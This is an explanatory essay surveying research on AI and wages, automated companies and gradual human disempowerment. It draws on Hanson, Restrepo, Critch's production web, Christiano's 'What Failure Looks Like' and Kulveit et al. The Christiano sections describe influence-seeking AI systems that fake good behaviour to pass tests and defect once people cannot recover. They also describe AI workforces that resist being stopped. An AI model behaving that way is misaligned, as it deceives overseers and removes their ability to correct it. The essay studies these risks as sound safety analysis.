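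Hanson therefore advised people to own more than their ability to work. They should buy shares and property, or trade part of their future wages for other assets, and save more if they could do neither. In a footnote, he gave the same advice in case AI arrived before uploads. People who are not ems gain only if they own a stake in the firms that lend to ems and a large part of em wages goes to repaying those loans. Hanson conceded that many people would not prepare and would later ask politicians for help. In that case, he preferred taxing ems to banning them, though he noted that this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich if each copy is counted separately.

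### When machines stop helping wages

Machines have been replacing workers for two centuries, yet average wages have risen enormously. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), built a model to explain how this could be true and still end in falling wages. Output Y is given by

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

where A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. Labour consists of human workers, H, plus any machines intelligent enough to replace them, U.

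At first such machines cost more than they could earn, so nobody builds them. The human wage is then αY/H, a fixed fraction of output per person, and it rises as the economy grows. Ordinary computers help it rise. Once computers are cheap enough, investors build machine workers until a unit of labour earns no more than a unit of computer hardware. From then on, if interest rates are steady, wages fall as fast as computer prices.

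Growth speeds up because labour no longer depends on slow human population growth. Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02, with technology improving by 1% a year, population growing by 1.5% a year and computer prices halving every two years. Without machine workers, the economy grows by 4.3% a year. With them, it grows by 45% a year and doubles about every 18 months. Hanson considered these choices conservative because he assumed strongly diminishing returns and did not let faster growth speed up technology. But he also assumed that capital never wears out and that machine workers are available immediately, which makes the modelled change faster than a real one could be.

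A second version has many kinds of job, from those where humans have little advantage over computers to those where they have a lot. Each job makes the others more valuable, so when a computer takes one job, the value of work in the rest rises. Wages can rise for a long time as a result, then fall sharply when few jobs are left for humans. In one example, humans' advantage over computers is three times as large at the job three quarters of the way along this range as at the job one quarter of the way along. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22% a year, computers go from doing 25% of jobs to 75% in only four years.

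Human wages keep rising with the economy, instead of falling, if people continue to spend a fixed share of their income on services that only humans can provide. When Hanson set the exponent for such work at 0.05, the economy still doubled every 27 months. Even without such jobs, human income can rise if humans keep a constant share of capital.

### The return of Malthus

The Malthusian problem is that the cost of living can rise as wages fall. Korinek and Stiglitz (2018) discuss how people might avoid a Malthusian future in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*. They draw on a model that Anton Korinek presented that year in *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus*, in which humans and artificial agents both supply labour and use resources to survive and multiply. Making another artificial agent takes fewer and fewer resources, while the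 resources needed to raise a human hardly change. The agents multiply and bid up the price of land and energy, which humans also need. People might not starve, but fewer would feel able to afford children, and the human population would decline.

This happens only if the agents work for themselves. If humans own the agents, the owners receive the earnings. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest forbidding people to sell their rights to land and energy, or paying them an income that rises with the prices of both. Otherwise, people who are less patient than the agents might sell their rights too early, because the agents could outbid any human buyer.

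In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh ask when wages would fall. They divide work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing power a machine needs for each. In their model, machines can do every task up to a certain point in this ranking, and that point keeps rising. Automation makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of tasks that only people can do, but it also crowds people into fewer tasks. Whether wages fall depends on how quickly investors build enough machines to do the automated tasks.

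Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, in units that are equally good at automated tasks. Labour stays scarce, and earns more than capital, as long as

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

If machines can do 80% of tasks, a unit of labour earns more than a unit of capital only when there are more than four units of capital for each unit of labour. At 95%, there must be more than 19, and at 100% no amount is enough. Below the threshold, some people have to do tasks that machines can also do, so a unit of labour earns the same as a unit of capital. Wages can therefore collapse while there are still tasks that only people can do.

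Korinek and Suh simulate four cases:

- **Steady automation:** machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Output and wages both rise, with output growing by about 2% a year.
- **Full automation in 20 years:** wages rise a little, then collapse before automation is complete. Output eventually grows by 18% a year.
- **Full automation in 5 years:** wages collapse after about three years.
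- **A burst of automation, then a slowdown:** wages collapse, but start to recover after about nine years, once investment has caught up.

These dates depend on the numbers assumed in the model. The results also change if an input such as minerals is in fixed supply. When minerals account for a tenth of output, wages peak after about ten years and then fall, even with steady automation. But if AI speeds up research, technology may improve fast enough to raise wages.

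### A floor under wages?

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) is more hopeful about the level of wages. He assumes that machines can do any work with enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. The economy cannot keep growing without *bottleneck* work, such as producing food and energy. *Supplementary* work, perhaps including hospitality and the arts, can stay at a fixed amount without holding growth back. Machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, while some supplementary work may be left entirely to people.

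A person's wage then cannot exceed the value of the computing power that could do the same work. This limit is close to the hardware term in Hanson's rule, but wages in Restrepo's model settle at a constant level. Total wages are at least as high as before machines could do everything, but the labour share still goes to zero because output keeps growing while wages stay constant.

Restrepo argues for the floor by imagining a few workers who move to a zone without AI, where they would produce things as they used to and earn their old wages. In an efficient economy, moving them cannot raise total output, so they must already be earning at least that much outside the zone.

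Restrepo's result differs from Hanson's because the two models assume different scarce inputs. In Restrepo's main model, only computing power and human skill limit output, so another unit of computing power is always worth the same. In Hanson's, computers need other capital to work with, so each extra computer adds less. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument can fail if the zone needs land or energy that the AI economy also wants. Wages and land income combined would still rise, but that does not help someone who owns no land.

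Some economists first respond to fears about automation by citing comparative advantage. David Ricardo showed that two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively well. Machines might likewise leave some work to people. Restrepo agrees that people would still have useful work, but not that this would make their wages grow. If machines did half the bottleneck tasks and people did the rest, the machines' half would expand while the human half stayed the same size, and it would soon be worth using machines for both. Comparative advantage also does not guarantee that wages will cover food and rent. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, warns that wages might not cover them, despite the long history of rising pay.

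Physical work could delay the fall. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends Restrepo's model with the observation that movement and perception, which feel easy to people, are hard for machines. In its main example, the labour share falls to about half as machines take over mental work, stays there for a long time, and reaches zero by year 100. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that the limit will be people's ability to check what AI produces. If AI work grows faster than checking, faulty work that looks useful builds up and damages the economy. Human checkers would therefore stay valuable for as long as machines could not check the work reliably.

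People may also prefer that humans do some jobs, such as priest and judge, which Korinek and Suh call "nostalgic jobs". They find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. The economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell discuss a similar "relational sector" in the interview *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026). Restrepo doubts that the preference would survive a large enough difference in quality; few parents would refuse a much better diagnosis for a sick child because a machine made it.

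Wages could also stay high without such a preference. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* gives an example in which machines can produce everything alone, but people still add something that extra machines cannot fully replace. Wages then rise as capital grows, even though the labour share is low. Hanson's result requires machine workers to be very close substitutes for people, which ems are almost by definition.

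### The evidence so far

Wages have risen in the past even as labour's share of income fell. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that the decline in labour's share accounted for 16% of real wage growth in the United States between 1954 and 2019. In their model, each ratio of capital to labour has a labour share at which wages are highest. When the share is above this level, automation lowers it but raises wages, because the growth in output more than offsets labour's smaller share. They estimate that the share is still above this level in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries.

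This is consistent with Hanson's model, in which wages also rise for a long time before they fall. In the earlier example, wages fell because the labour share shrank twelvefold while output rose only tenfold. If output had risen fifteenfold, wages would have gone up. But data from before 2020 cannot show what happens when machines can do most jobs.

Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* projects several paths up to 2030. In the most extreme, output is 32% higher, and wages in jobs that consist mainly of mental work are 11.5% lower, than they would have been without AI. Wages in other jobs are higher than they would have been, so even this scenario is far from a general collapse in wages. These figures are an AI company's projections.

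The amount of hardware in the world does not by itself determine how many workers AI could replace, because that also depends on how much computing the work takes. Restrepo puts total computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second, and a human brain at between 10^15 and 10^18, so the world's computers equal between a thousand and a million brains. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* instead assumes that an hour of mental work takes 10^14 operations, roughly the amount needed to run a language model. At that rate, the same computers could do the work of 36 billion people. Since wages have not collapsed, either most work takes far more computing power than this or AI cannot yet do it.

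### Who owns the capital

In most of these models, a growing share of income goes to whoever owns the machines. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) give a modern version of Hanson's advice in *Life after work*, written for the website of their company, Mechanize, which aims to automate work. They expect full automation to push wages down, possibly below subsistence, but to make most people much better off through investment income and cheaper goods. But people with few investments would need help from others.

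The bioethicist James Hughes had objected to Hanson's version in a 2006 email debate. Hughes said that although he owned shares in mutual funds, he still felt that elites he could not hold to account were deciding his future. He wanted a guaranteed basic income, and regulation to slow the change. Hanson asked who exactly should pay whom. He pointed out that one copied worker might be very poor while its family of a million copies was rich, and that a human would have a much higher income than a copied worker but would also need much more to survive. He also argued that the only way to keep copied workers' wages far above the cost of hardware would be to prevent most of them from existing.

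Hughes's complaint about power does not depend on how one counts the poor. Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that owning capital will not preserve people's power. A share gives its owner a legal claim, which is worth something only if courts, officials and managers honour it. If machines do most of those jobs, human owners depend on machines to protect them from other machines. Korinek and Stiglitz made a similar point about AI far more intelligent than people, comparing humans to a two-year-old trying to enforce property rights against adults.

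Hanson's answer was that violence is more likely between groups that live apart, so he wanted ems to live, trade and borrow alongside everyone else. Ems who took human property would set a precedent that could threaten their own, much as short people who killed all the tall ones might wonder which group would be next. This protection is weaker if the law can easily separate the groups, for example if ems can write a rule that applies only to biological humans.

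People could also lose the economic influence they have as savers. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, point out that workers' savings help pay for the machines that replace them, so automation can run short of funding if it reduces wages too quickly. At a point they call *breakaway*, savings from the income of capital and machine labour are enough to pay for further automation. This can happen even if the next step in automation reduces total output, as long as it moves enough income to owners who save it. After breakaway, investors no longer need workers' savings, even if they still need workers' labour.

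Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing the income from it. Both would reach people who never bought shares. Both policies would also depend on governments continuing to pay people whose work and taxes they no longer needed.

### When the worker is a trained model

Companies today can copy trained AI models, not human minds, but much of Hanson's wage rule still applies. Each copy needs hardware, and the developer spreads the cost of training over all the hours that the copies work. Developers can spread that cost further with a general model than with an em, because the same training is useful in many occupations. If the copies do ten billion hours of work, a billion dollars of training adds ten cents to the cost of each hour. But developers replace their models often, so they have less time to earn the money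 back.

The premium works differently for models because their owners set the price, whereas an em has to be willing to do the job. A developer with no close rivals can charge just under the cost of a human worker, and people will still lose their jobs to its model. Competition between developers would bring the price down towards $1.05. Most of the developer's benefit would then go to customers, but the workers would be no better off.

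Ownership makes a bigger difference. Edhan and Hellman call AI *artificial labour* because it does the work of a person, but people can own and accumulate it like capital. An em that has paid off its loan can keep its wages and perhaps buy shares, whereas all of a model's earnings go to its owner. An em economy could therefore have a high labour share, with trillions of workers each earning very little, while the labour share in an economy of models could fall to almost nothing.

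Hanson could also defend low em wages by saying that the ems would be glad to be alive. That defence applies to models only if they have experiences that matter morally. If they do not, the case for an economy of models depends on how much of the new wealth reaches people.

AI models also differ from ems in being much better at some tasks than others. An em can do whatever the original person could, so it can take over a whole job once it is cheap enough, but an AI model may do most of a lawyer's work and fail at the rest. This makes the bottlenecks in the economists' models more important and the order in which jobs disappear harder to predict. In Restrepo's model, if computing power is scarce, machines take over gradually and total wages rise as they do. If computing power is plentiful and AI's abilities are the limit, workers can lose a task as soon as someone works out how to automate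 it, and wages can drop suddenly. People in the last jobs to go might earn very high pay for a while and could use it to follow Hanson's advice and buy assets, while those in the first jobs to go would have less time and money to do so.

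## Companies that no longer need people

If machines do all the work, their owners can live on the profits as long as they control the companies that run the machines. Hans Moravec, Scott Alexander and Andrew Critch each imagined how owners could lose that control. In their accounts, automated companies supply one another with materials, machines and money, until they could carry on much as before if every person disappeared.

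### Moravec's automated industries

In *Mind Children*, Moravec predicted that machines would eventually maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without human help. Knowledge and skills, which people have always had to teach one another, could then pass directly from one generation of machines to the next. He thought of these machines as humanity's offspring and did not regret that they would take over.

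Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, argued that as robots took over farming and manufacturing, most people would find work serving or amusing each other. They would still have to buy food and goods, using money from customers who worked in farming and manufacturing. Each time a robot replaced one of those workers, less money would come back, because robots do not buy services or entertainment. In the extreme case, robots would fill warehouses with goods that nobody could afford. Business owners would go on spending their profits, but Moravec doubted that a majority of voters would accept living on whatever a few hereditary capitalists chose to spend. He expected them to tax the companies and pay everyone a pension, gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth.

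People would then depend on companies with no human staff. Moravec expected voters to control these companies through laws and taxes, since robots would have no vote. Customers would be human too, so a company that stopped pleasing people would go bankrupt. He also wanted the law built into each company's software, so that the company would not try to cheat. "Police" clauses would make companies act together against any company that broke the law, by refusing to trade with it or by using force. Antitrust rules would split up any company that grew too large.

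Moravec thought these controls would weaken in space. High taxes on Earth and the need for huge experiments would push companies to do their research in space. A small robot colony could land on an asteroid and use local materials to grow to almost any size. If the parent company failed, its research division would have no customers and no taxes to pay, and would rarely meet a situation that its built-in laws covered. Those laws would matter less and less as the division redesigned itself. In a 1995 interview for *Wired*, recorded by Elon University, Moravec called the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". The article adds that this wildlife would turn all the local materials into machines.

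According to *Robots* (The Futurist, 1999), a summary of Moravec's later book, people would own the automated companies only nominally, even on Earth. But Moravec still expected these companies to compete for human customers. In his account, a company escapes human control by moving far away. Alexander and Critch described ways companies could escape it without leaving Earth.

### The ascended economy

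Alexander's blog post *Ascended Economy?* (2016) begins with an ordinary company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor of the batteries wants to improve the world, the workers are supporting families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to take her child to football practice. The company exists to make a profit, but the profit serves all these other purposes.

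Suppose the company replaces its inventor with a program that searches for better designs, its workers with robots and its chief executive with business software. Each change raises profits and removes someone who wanted something besides profit. Next, an automated investment fund buys the company, which now makes batteries for trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could grow quickly and keep building mines, roads and factories, but none of this would serve people.

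Alexander then raised objections to his own scenario. The first companies could sell only to people. Later companies could sell to those companies, but every chain of sales still ended with a person. Similarly, a fund may own another fund that owns a company, but a person put in the first money. Two companies could in principle trade forever in a closed loop, with one using steel to make mining robots and the other using the robots to produce steel. But no customer has a reason to pay for such a loop, so it would have to form by accident.

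Small accidents of this kind have happened. Two pricing programs once pushed a book on fly genetics above $20 million. Alexander also thought that small errors could build up along a chain of companies, each serving the next slightly imperfectly. If every link preserved 99% of what the final customer wanted, a hundred links would preserve 0.99^100, or about 37%. In practice, customers notice when a product is useless and stop paying for it, which corrects many of these errors.

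Even if the profits did reach people, Alexander expected the companies to be very hard to regulate. Companies with human managers already look for loopholes, and automated ones would have only the scruples someone had programmed into them. He imagined a ride-hailing program that takes payment in Bitcoin and offers a share of its income to anyone who lends it computing power. If a government arrested the programmer, the program would keep running, and stopping it would require arresting every driver and passenger. Controlling companies would then change from a mainly political problem to one of aligning AI, which Alexander considered much harder.

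Alexander did not expect this future, because he thought a superintelligent AI would probably emerge from a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it. He was describing what might happen if Hanson was right that there would be no sudden takeoff but wrong that the workers would be copies of human minds.

### The production web, step by step

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) tells a similar story in more detail. In its first version, 1a, it goes like this:

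1. **Management software.** Researchers publish a method that combines language skills with planning. Competing companies use it to build assistants that study a firm's cash flow, messages and working relationships and recommend decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them, and can even settle some conflicts between people.
2. **Pressure to adopt it.** Companies that use the software heavily do better, and the rest start to fall behind. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at many levels, sometimes including the chief executive.
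3. **Trade among automated firms.** The most automated companies make deals faster, so they increasingly deal with each other. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities join with robotic manufacturers to form a *production web*, which can run with no input from outside. One of them builds an engineering assistant that improves the management software. Within a few years, most of their human workers have left with generous retirement packages.
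4. **Regulators fall behind.** Banks run by people are too slow, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the records they relied on. Even board members cannot tell whether their companies are serving people or only keeping them quiet. The courts are little help, because competition law mostly asks whether consumers are worse off, and goods have never been cheaper.
5. **Depletion.** By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies' facilities, which are also too well defended to shut down. The companies no longer have to keep people happy. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines do not, gradually run out.

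Critch says these companies roughly aim to maximise production in their industries. Their actual aims depend on what the early software learned during training, and nobody can read those aims from the networks that contain them.

People remain customers until late in this story, so Alexander's argument about chains of sales applies for most of it. Their being customers doesn't protect anyone, because cheap goods keep customers and courts from objecting. Moravec's controls fail one after another, because laws depend on regulators who can follow what companies do, and customers have power only while the companies need their money.

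### What makes a process agent-agnostic

Critch retells the story twice, changing who does what.

| | Version 1a | Version 1b | Version 1c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First jobs to go | Management | Engineering | Management |
| Money | Companies stop using banks | As in 1a | Some banks automate and keep up |
| Regulators | Lose track of the companies | As in 1a | Demand detailed reports, then relax their rules |
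| Result | Extinction | Extinction | Extinction |

In version 1b, companies use a coding assistant to build software that negotiates deals, and management software comes later. In version 1c, regulators make the companies explain how their spending benefits society. But countries with looser rules attract more of the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either loosen their rules or lose importance. When people ask their governments to shut the companies down, the governments find they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

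Critch calls this kind of process a *robust agent-agnostic process*, or RAAP. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and that person catches up, so the process is robust. The people at the front choose the way, but who is at the front can change, so the process is also agent-agnostic, meaning that it does not depend much on who plays which part. Persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else can even be easier than persuading one person to leave the group.

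A RAAP is robust because some *control loop* corrects departures from its course, as a thermostat does when a room gets too cold. In the production web, the control loop is competition to produce. If one company keeps its human managers, it makes deals more slowly and loses business to companies that have replaced theirs. The automated share of the economy grows anyway, and the slow company has to catch up or shrink. If Critch is right, we can predict that management and engineering will both end up automated without knowing which comes first.

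One approach that might help is to make sure that each AI system and company strongly opposes pushing people aside. Another is to weaken the competition, for instance with agreements that let companies slow down together. Critch wants both, though he admits that nobody has worked out how much competitive pressure would be tolerable in any given industry. He also thinks some RAAPs are good. Private regulators competing to offer better ways of controlling AI might form one.

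Critch chose the ending of all three stories, so their agreement does not show that the process is robust. Swapping managers for engineers is also an easy test, because nobody in version 1b tries to stop the process. Version 1c is more informative because regulators do resist and competition between countries defeats them, but we have only Critch's word that it would. A reader who otherwise admired the post pointed out that large companies can stay inefficient for years and that customers can turn against automation. Both would slow the control loop and might give governments time to act.

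Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe had described dangers of this kind in 2019. People usually divide the risks of AI into misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system goes wrong. *Structural risk* comes instead from the situation people are in, such as a race that nobody can safely leave. One event can fit more than one category. If a false alarm sets off a war between automated defences, the war is an accident, but Critch points out that the two sides' distrust and threats also helped cause it. He adds the control loop to the idea of structural risk to explain why the danger persists when someone tries to remove it.

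A year before his post, Critch and David Krueger published *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, or ARCHES. It sorts problems by how many people and AI systems they involve. In *single/single delegation*, one person, or a group acting as one, hands a task to one system. A board that wants its management software to follow instructions would be an example. Most alignment research deals with this case. *Multi/multi delegation* involves many people and many systems, as in the production web. ARCHES also treats unemployment caused by automation as a possible slippery slope to extinction.

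### Christiano's whimper and bang

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had described a similar loss of control in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). He starts with the difference between persuading Bob to vote for Alice and helping Bob decide whether he should. A campaign can get better at persuading Bob by trying many messages and seeing which work, but it can't learn to help him decide in the same way, because no quick measurement shows whether he made a good choice. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than their real control over resources.

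Christiano describes a scenario he calls "going out with a whimper", in which machine learning makes people much better at pursuing whatever they can measure. At first this is mostly useful, but companies that AI optimises for profit eventually increase it by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Shareholders get richer on paper and may try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers only make them believe that they are succeeding. People can correct a bad measure for a while. As the system gets more complicated, they need AI to find the corrections too, and they have to judge that AI by something they can measure. Some countries may slow down, but they then fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano doubts that everyone would ever agree, at any one moment, that things had gone wrong.

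The second part of Christiano's account is about AI systems that seek influence. Training searches through huge numbers of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence has a reason to score well, because high scores lead people to use and trust it. Tests for good behaviour might not catch it, since it would try to pass them. He did not know how often training would produce such systems. Because training changes a system gradually, it might settle on the intended goal before the system was clever enough to pretend.

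At first, influence-seeking systems would mostly make themselves useful. The danger comes when so many of them run important services that people could not recover if they all failed together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might then cause a few systems to fail, which would disrupt others. Once recovery was impossible, systems that had been behaving well would no longer have a reason to. Christiano calls this "going out with a bang". It could also happen quietly. For example, military leaders might one day give an order and find that nobody carries it out.

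Christiano's whimper is close to Critch's production web, but Christiano presents both parts of his account as what happens if nobody solves *intent alignment*, which means getting an AI system to try to do what its user wants. Critch thinks that companies could make a lot of progress on intent alignment and still end up in a production web.

### If each firm serves its shareholders, where does the harm enter?

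Christiano questioned this shortly after Critch published his post. He considered a case in which every company has an AI chief executive that serves its shareholders. The companies would still automate everything, trade with each other and produce as efficiently as they could, so the first three steps of the production web can happen without harm. The shareholders would own more and more, and they could spend it on whatever they liked. If food or oxygen were running out, they would want the company to protect the supply, and an AI that served them would do so. It would also warn the board if the company was heading for disaster.

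Critch replied that the board would have told the AI not to stop and ask. At first the AI meets regularly with the board, which corrects its decisions. These meetings slow the company down, and competitors that hold fewer of them pull ahead, so the board tells the AI to decide more by itself. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they have no agreement to stop together, and competition law may make one harder to reach. In this account, the harm arises because the companies fail to coordinate.

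Christiano did not think this counted as successful alignment, because an AI that keeps the board happy while moving further and further from what the board really wants is a standard example of what alignment research tries to prevent. The disagreement was partly about words. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and thinks that small shortfalls can add up. He pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. This argument works like Alexander's long chain of companies and has the same weakness, which is that it assumes nobody corrects the errors along the way.

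They also disagreed about how expensive it is to look after people. If a company that ignores human needs has a big advantage, competition will favour it even when every other company is well aligned. Christiano thought the advantage was tiny. He imagined an economy where people save 99% of their income on average, and one person saves only 95%. By the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, he estimated, this person's share of it would have fallen by about half. A simple model makes the loss even smaller. If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction of income saved, the person's wealth grows by a factor of

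10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,900

so their share falls by about 31%, while they become thousands of times richer. Keeping people alive and comfortable would cost only a small part of such an economy.

Critch agreed that the cost was tiny in the long run, but he worried about the early years. In his example, two cultures both want to preserve human values, but a group within the first culture cares only about efficiency. That group's companies make the first culture more powerful, so the second allows a similar group to grow. Each step is too small to make leaders negotiate, but the steps add up to a large change. Christiano asked why people who only want power would beat people who care about others and also invest. Critch answered that the easiest way to gain influence is often to fund or copy the ruthless companies, which might also cooperate well because their aims are simple. But as Christiano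 noted, these companies compete with each other for profit. An American manufacturer that gives its best ideas to a Chinese rival will do worse than one that sells them.

I find no good answer to this last point in Critch's story, and the companies would need one in order to cooperate better than the governments that regulate them.

Carl Shulman, another researcher, questioned whether governments would let this happen. A few large powers control much of the world economy, and they already regulate companies for far less serious reasons than preventing human extinction. Honest AI advisers would warn leaders that they and everyone else were going to die. Because there are so few of these powers, Shulman thought they could reach an agreement, much as they have avoided nuclear war. He accepted that competition was dangerous, but mainly because it would push people to give badly aligned systems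 too much freedom. Critch was less confident. He estimated at least a 10% chance this century that competing cultures would gradually give up control until humanity died out, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single power.

Rohin Shah, who had also reviewed Drexler's report, thought the story was plausible only if both coordination and alignment failed. If companies could coordinate, they would not have to use systems they distrusted, and if the systems were well aligned, using them would be much less dangerous. Shah guessed that one more technical researcher should work on alignment, but thought the person's own interest in each problem mattered more.

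Shah's view fits the production web as Critch wrote it, because the last step is hard to explain if the companies' AI systems are still trying to keep their shareholders alive. But Christiano's question leaves out people who own no shares. A company could serve its shareholders perfectly while using up land and water that other people need. Critch quotes a similar example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which a businessman called Bob knowingly uses an AI with strange long-term aims. Bob gets a great business and the AI gets control of the future, at the expense of everyone else, who had no part in the bargain.

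### Does competition force people to hand over decisions?

Critch's reply to Christiano depends on boards having to give up control to stay competitive. Drexler had argued in 2019 that this pressure is strong for some decisions and weak for others. A missile defence system or a trading program has to react faster than a person can, so anyone who insists on human control may lose. The pressure is weaker for strategy, because leaders usually have time to think, mistakes are more serious, and it is often unclear what counts as success. If an AI system can make an excellent decision, it can also offer several excellent options and let a person choose.

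Drexler argued that people can decide slowly on a strategy that can be carried out quickly. His example is American nuclear strategy, which officials have planned and revised over decades, but which allows for an immediate and overwhelming response. In an emergency, a leader could look through a short list of good options and pick one by instinct. Drexler expected that events would rarely call for a completely new strategy at superhuman speed. Because handing decisions to AI brings more risk and less benefit the higher the level of the decision, he thought senior leaders would keep their authority unless someone removed them.

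Drexler's exception for leaders who lose the trust of more powerful people matters a lot for companies. Shareholders can lose trust in a chief executive whose careful reviews are costing them money, and they can replace that person more easily than a country can replace a head of government for being slow.

The number of decisions also makes human review difficult. Suppose a company's software negotiates 10,000 deals a day, and a person needs ten minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take about 1,667 hours a day, or 208 people working eight-hour days. A competitor that checks only one deal in a hundred needs two or three people. Neither company has handed over its strategy, but thousands of unchecked deals can commit the competitor to suppliers, debts and products that its board never chose. In Critch's story, too, people hand over companies gradually.

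A list of options also helps only if people can tell which one is best. When they can't, according to Christiano, they can either approve a plan they don't understand and see what happens, or reject it and give up everything that AI could do beyond their understanding. Drexler wanted AI advisers to set out drawbacks and risks without trying to win approval for any option, but he conceded that competition might favour systems that tell people what they like to hear.

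Even a person who keeps the final say over a fast decision may have little real choice. In one of Critch's war stories, officials have instructions to retaliate if an automated warning system reports an attack. Their only information about the attack comes from that system, so when it malfunctions, they choose to retaliate and start a catastrophic war.

Drexler also pointed out that leaders can revise a long-term strategy when circumstances change. Christiano was less sure that they could take back work they had already delegated. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he imagined a world that had handed its work to 100 billion AI employees. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workforce would be powerful enough to stop them from trying. AIs that did not want to go back would be doing almost everything in the world. If the AIs had no such wishes and only followed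 instructions, people could still order them to stop, but would first have to find another way to feed everyone who depended on their work.

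## Institutions that stop depending on people

Moravec expected voters to keep automated companies in check by taxing them, and Restrepo suggested a universal income once economic growth no longer raised wages. Both plans require governments to keep serving citizens they no longer depend on. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues argued that nobody should count on this. In their view, economies, cultures and governments serve people tolerably well today partly because none of them can run without people. AI could remove that dependence even if no machine seized power or disobeyed an order.

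The authors are Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Duvenaud and David Krueger, who had earlier written ARCHES with Critch. A version of the paper, *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), appeared that July in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning. They make six claims:

1. Large social systems, such as economies and governments, broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
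2. People keep these systems aligned in two ways: explicitly, through actions such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems rely on human work and thought.
3. If the systems rely on people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
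5. The systems affect one another, so a problem in one can make the others worse.
6. If several of them drift far enough together, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence events, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

Public schools are an example of implicit alignment. Children cannot vote, but governments have paid to educate them, partly because employers needed skilled workers and armies needed motivated recruits. If machines did the work and the fighting, parents could still demand schools, but governments would have fewer reasons of their own to provide them. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook the influence they have from being needed because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

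### The economy

Consumer spending is about 70% of GDP in the United States. About 60% of GDP goes to labour, a share that has stayed roughly the same for over a century. People therefore do most of the producing and most of the buying. Someone in a rich country can count on finding coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it and customers have usually earned the money to buy it.

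The first figure is a share of spending and the second is a share of income, so one could fall without the other. Pensioners and shareholders are consumers too. If machines did all the work and their owners or the government passed the income on to households, people could still do 70% of the spending. Kulveit and colleagues accept this, but point out that this would require redistribution on a scale no country has tried.

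People would also lose some of their explicit influence. Workers can strike or refuse to work in an industry they think is harmful, but neither puts much pressure on an employer if capable machines can fill the jobs. Boycotts also become less effective as human customers become a smaller part of the market.

Competition would push companies to replace people with machines, as in Critch's production web, and so would regulation and expectations. Companies that employ people have to follow rules on pay and safety and contribute to social security, while few such rules apply to AI. A student who thinks AI will soon do a translator's job won't spend years training for it, and a company that thinks so won't pay for the training. This leaves fewer good translators, so customers have to rely on AI sooner than they otherwise would.

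### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, to include beliefs, habits and values as well as art and media, and they treat it as something that evolves. Some ideas spread because they help the people who hold them, as recipes and money do. Others spread by exploiting human weaknesses or by force. But until now every idea has needed people to carry it, which has limited the harm it could do, because a doctrine that ruined every community that adopted it would soon run out of followers.

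AI removes this limit, because machines can write, share and act on ideas themselves. Even a belief that was disastrous for people could keep spreading. Machines can also test thousands of versions of a message to find the one that is hardest to resist, which leaves people less time to learn how to resist it. Societies took decades to become wary of spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media.

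The paper's example of an idea that spreads easily through machines is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then make a model from a different company behave like Sydney. The character did little damage, and companies now usually train or adjust their models to suppress it. The example therefore shows that such patterns can spread, but not that people are unable to stop them.

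*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, praises the point about human carriers but doubts that culture would come to work against people's interests. It argues that even if machines produce most culture, people with money will still decide what to watch and read. Those who choose badly will visibly do worse, and others will copy the people who are thriving. This argument is weaker if culture also shapes what people consider thriving. Kulveit and colleagues note that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have made little sense to many earlier societies, so culture partly shapes the consumer wishes that are supposed to control it.

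### The state

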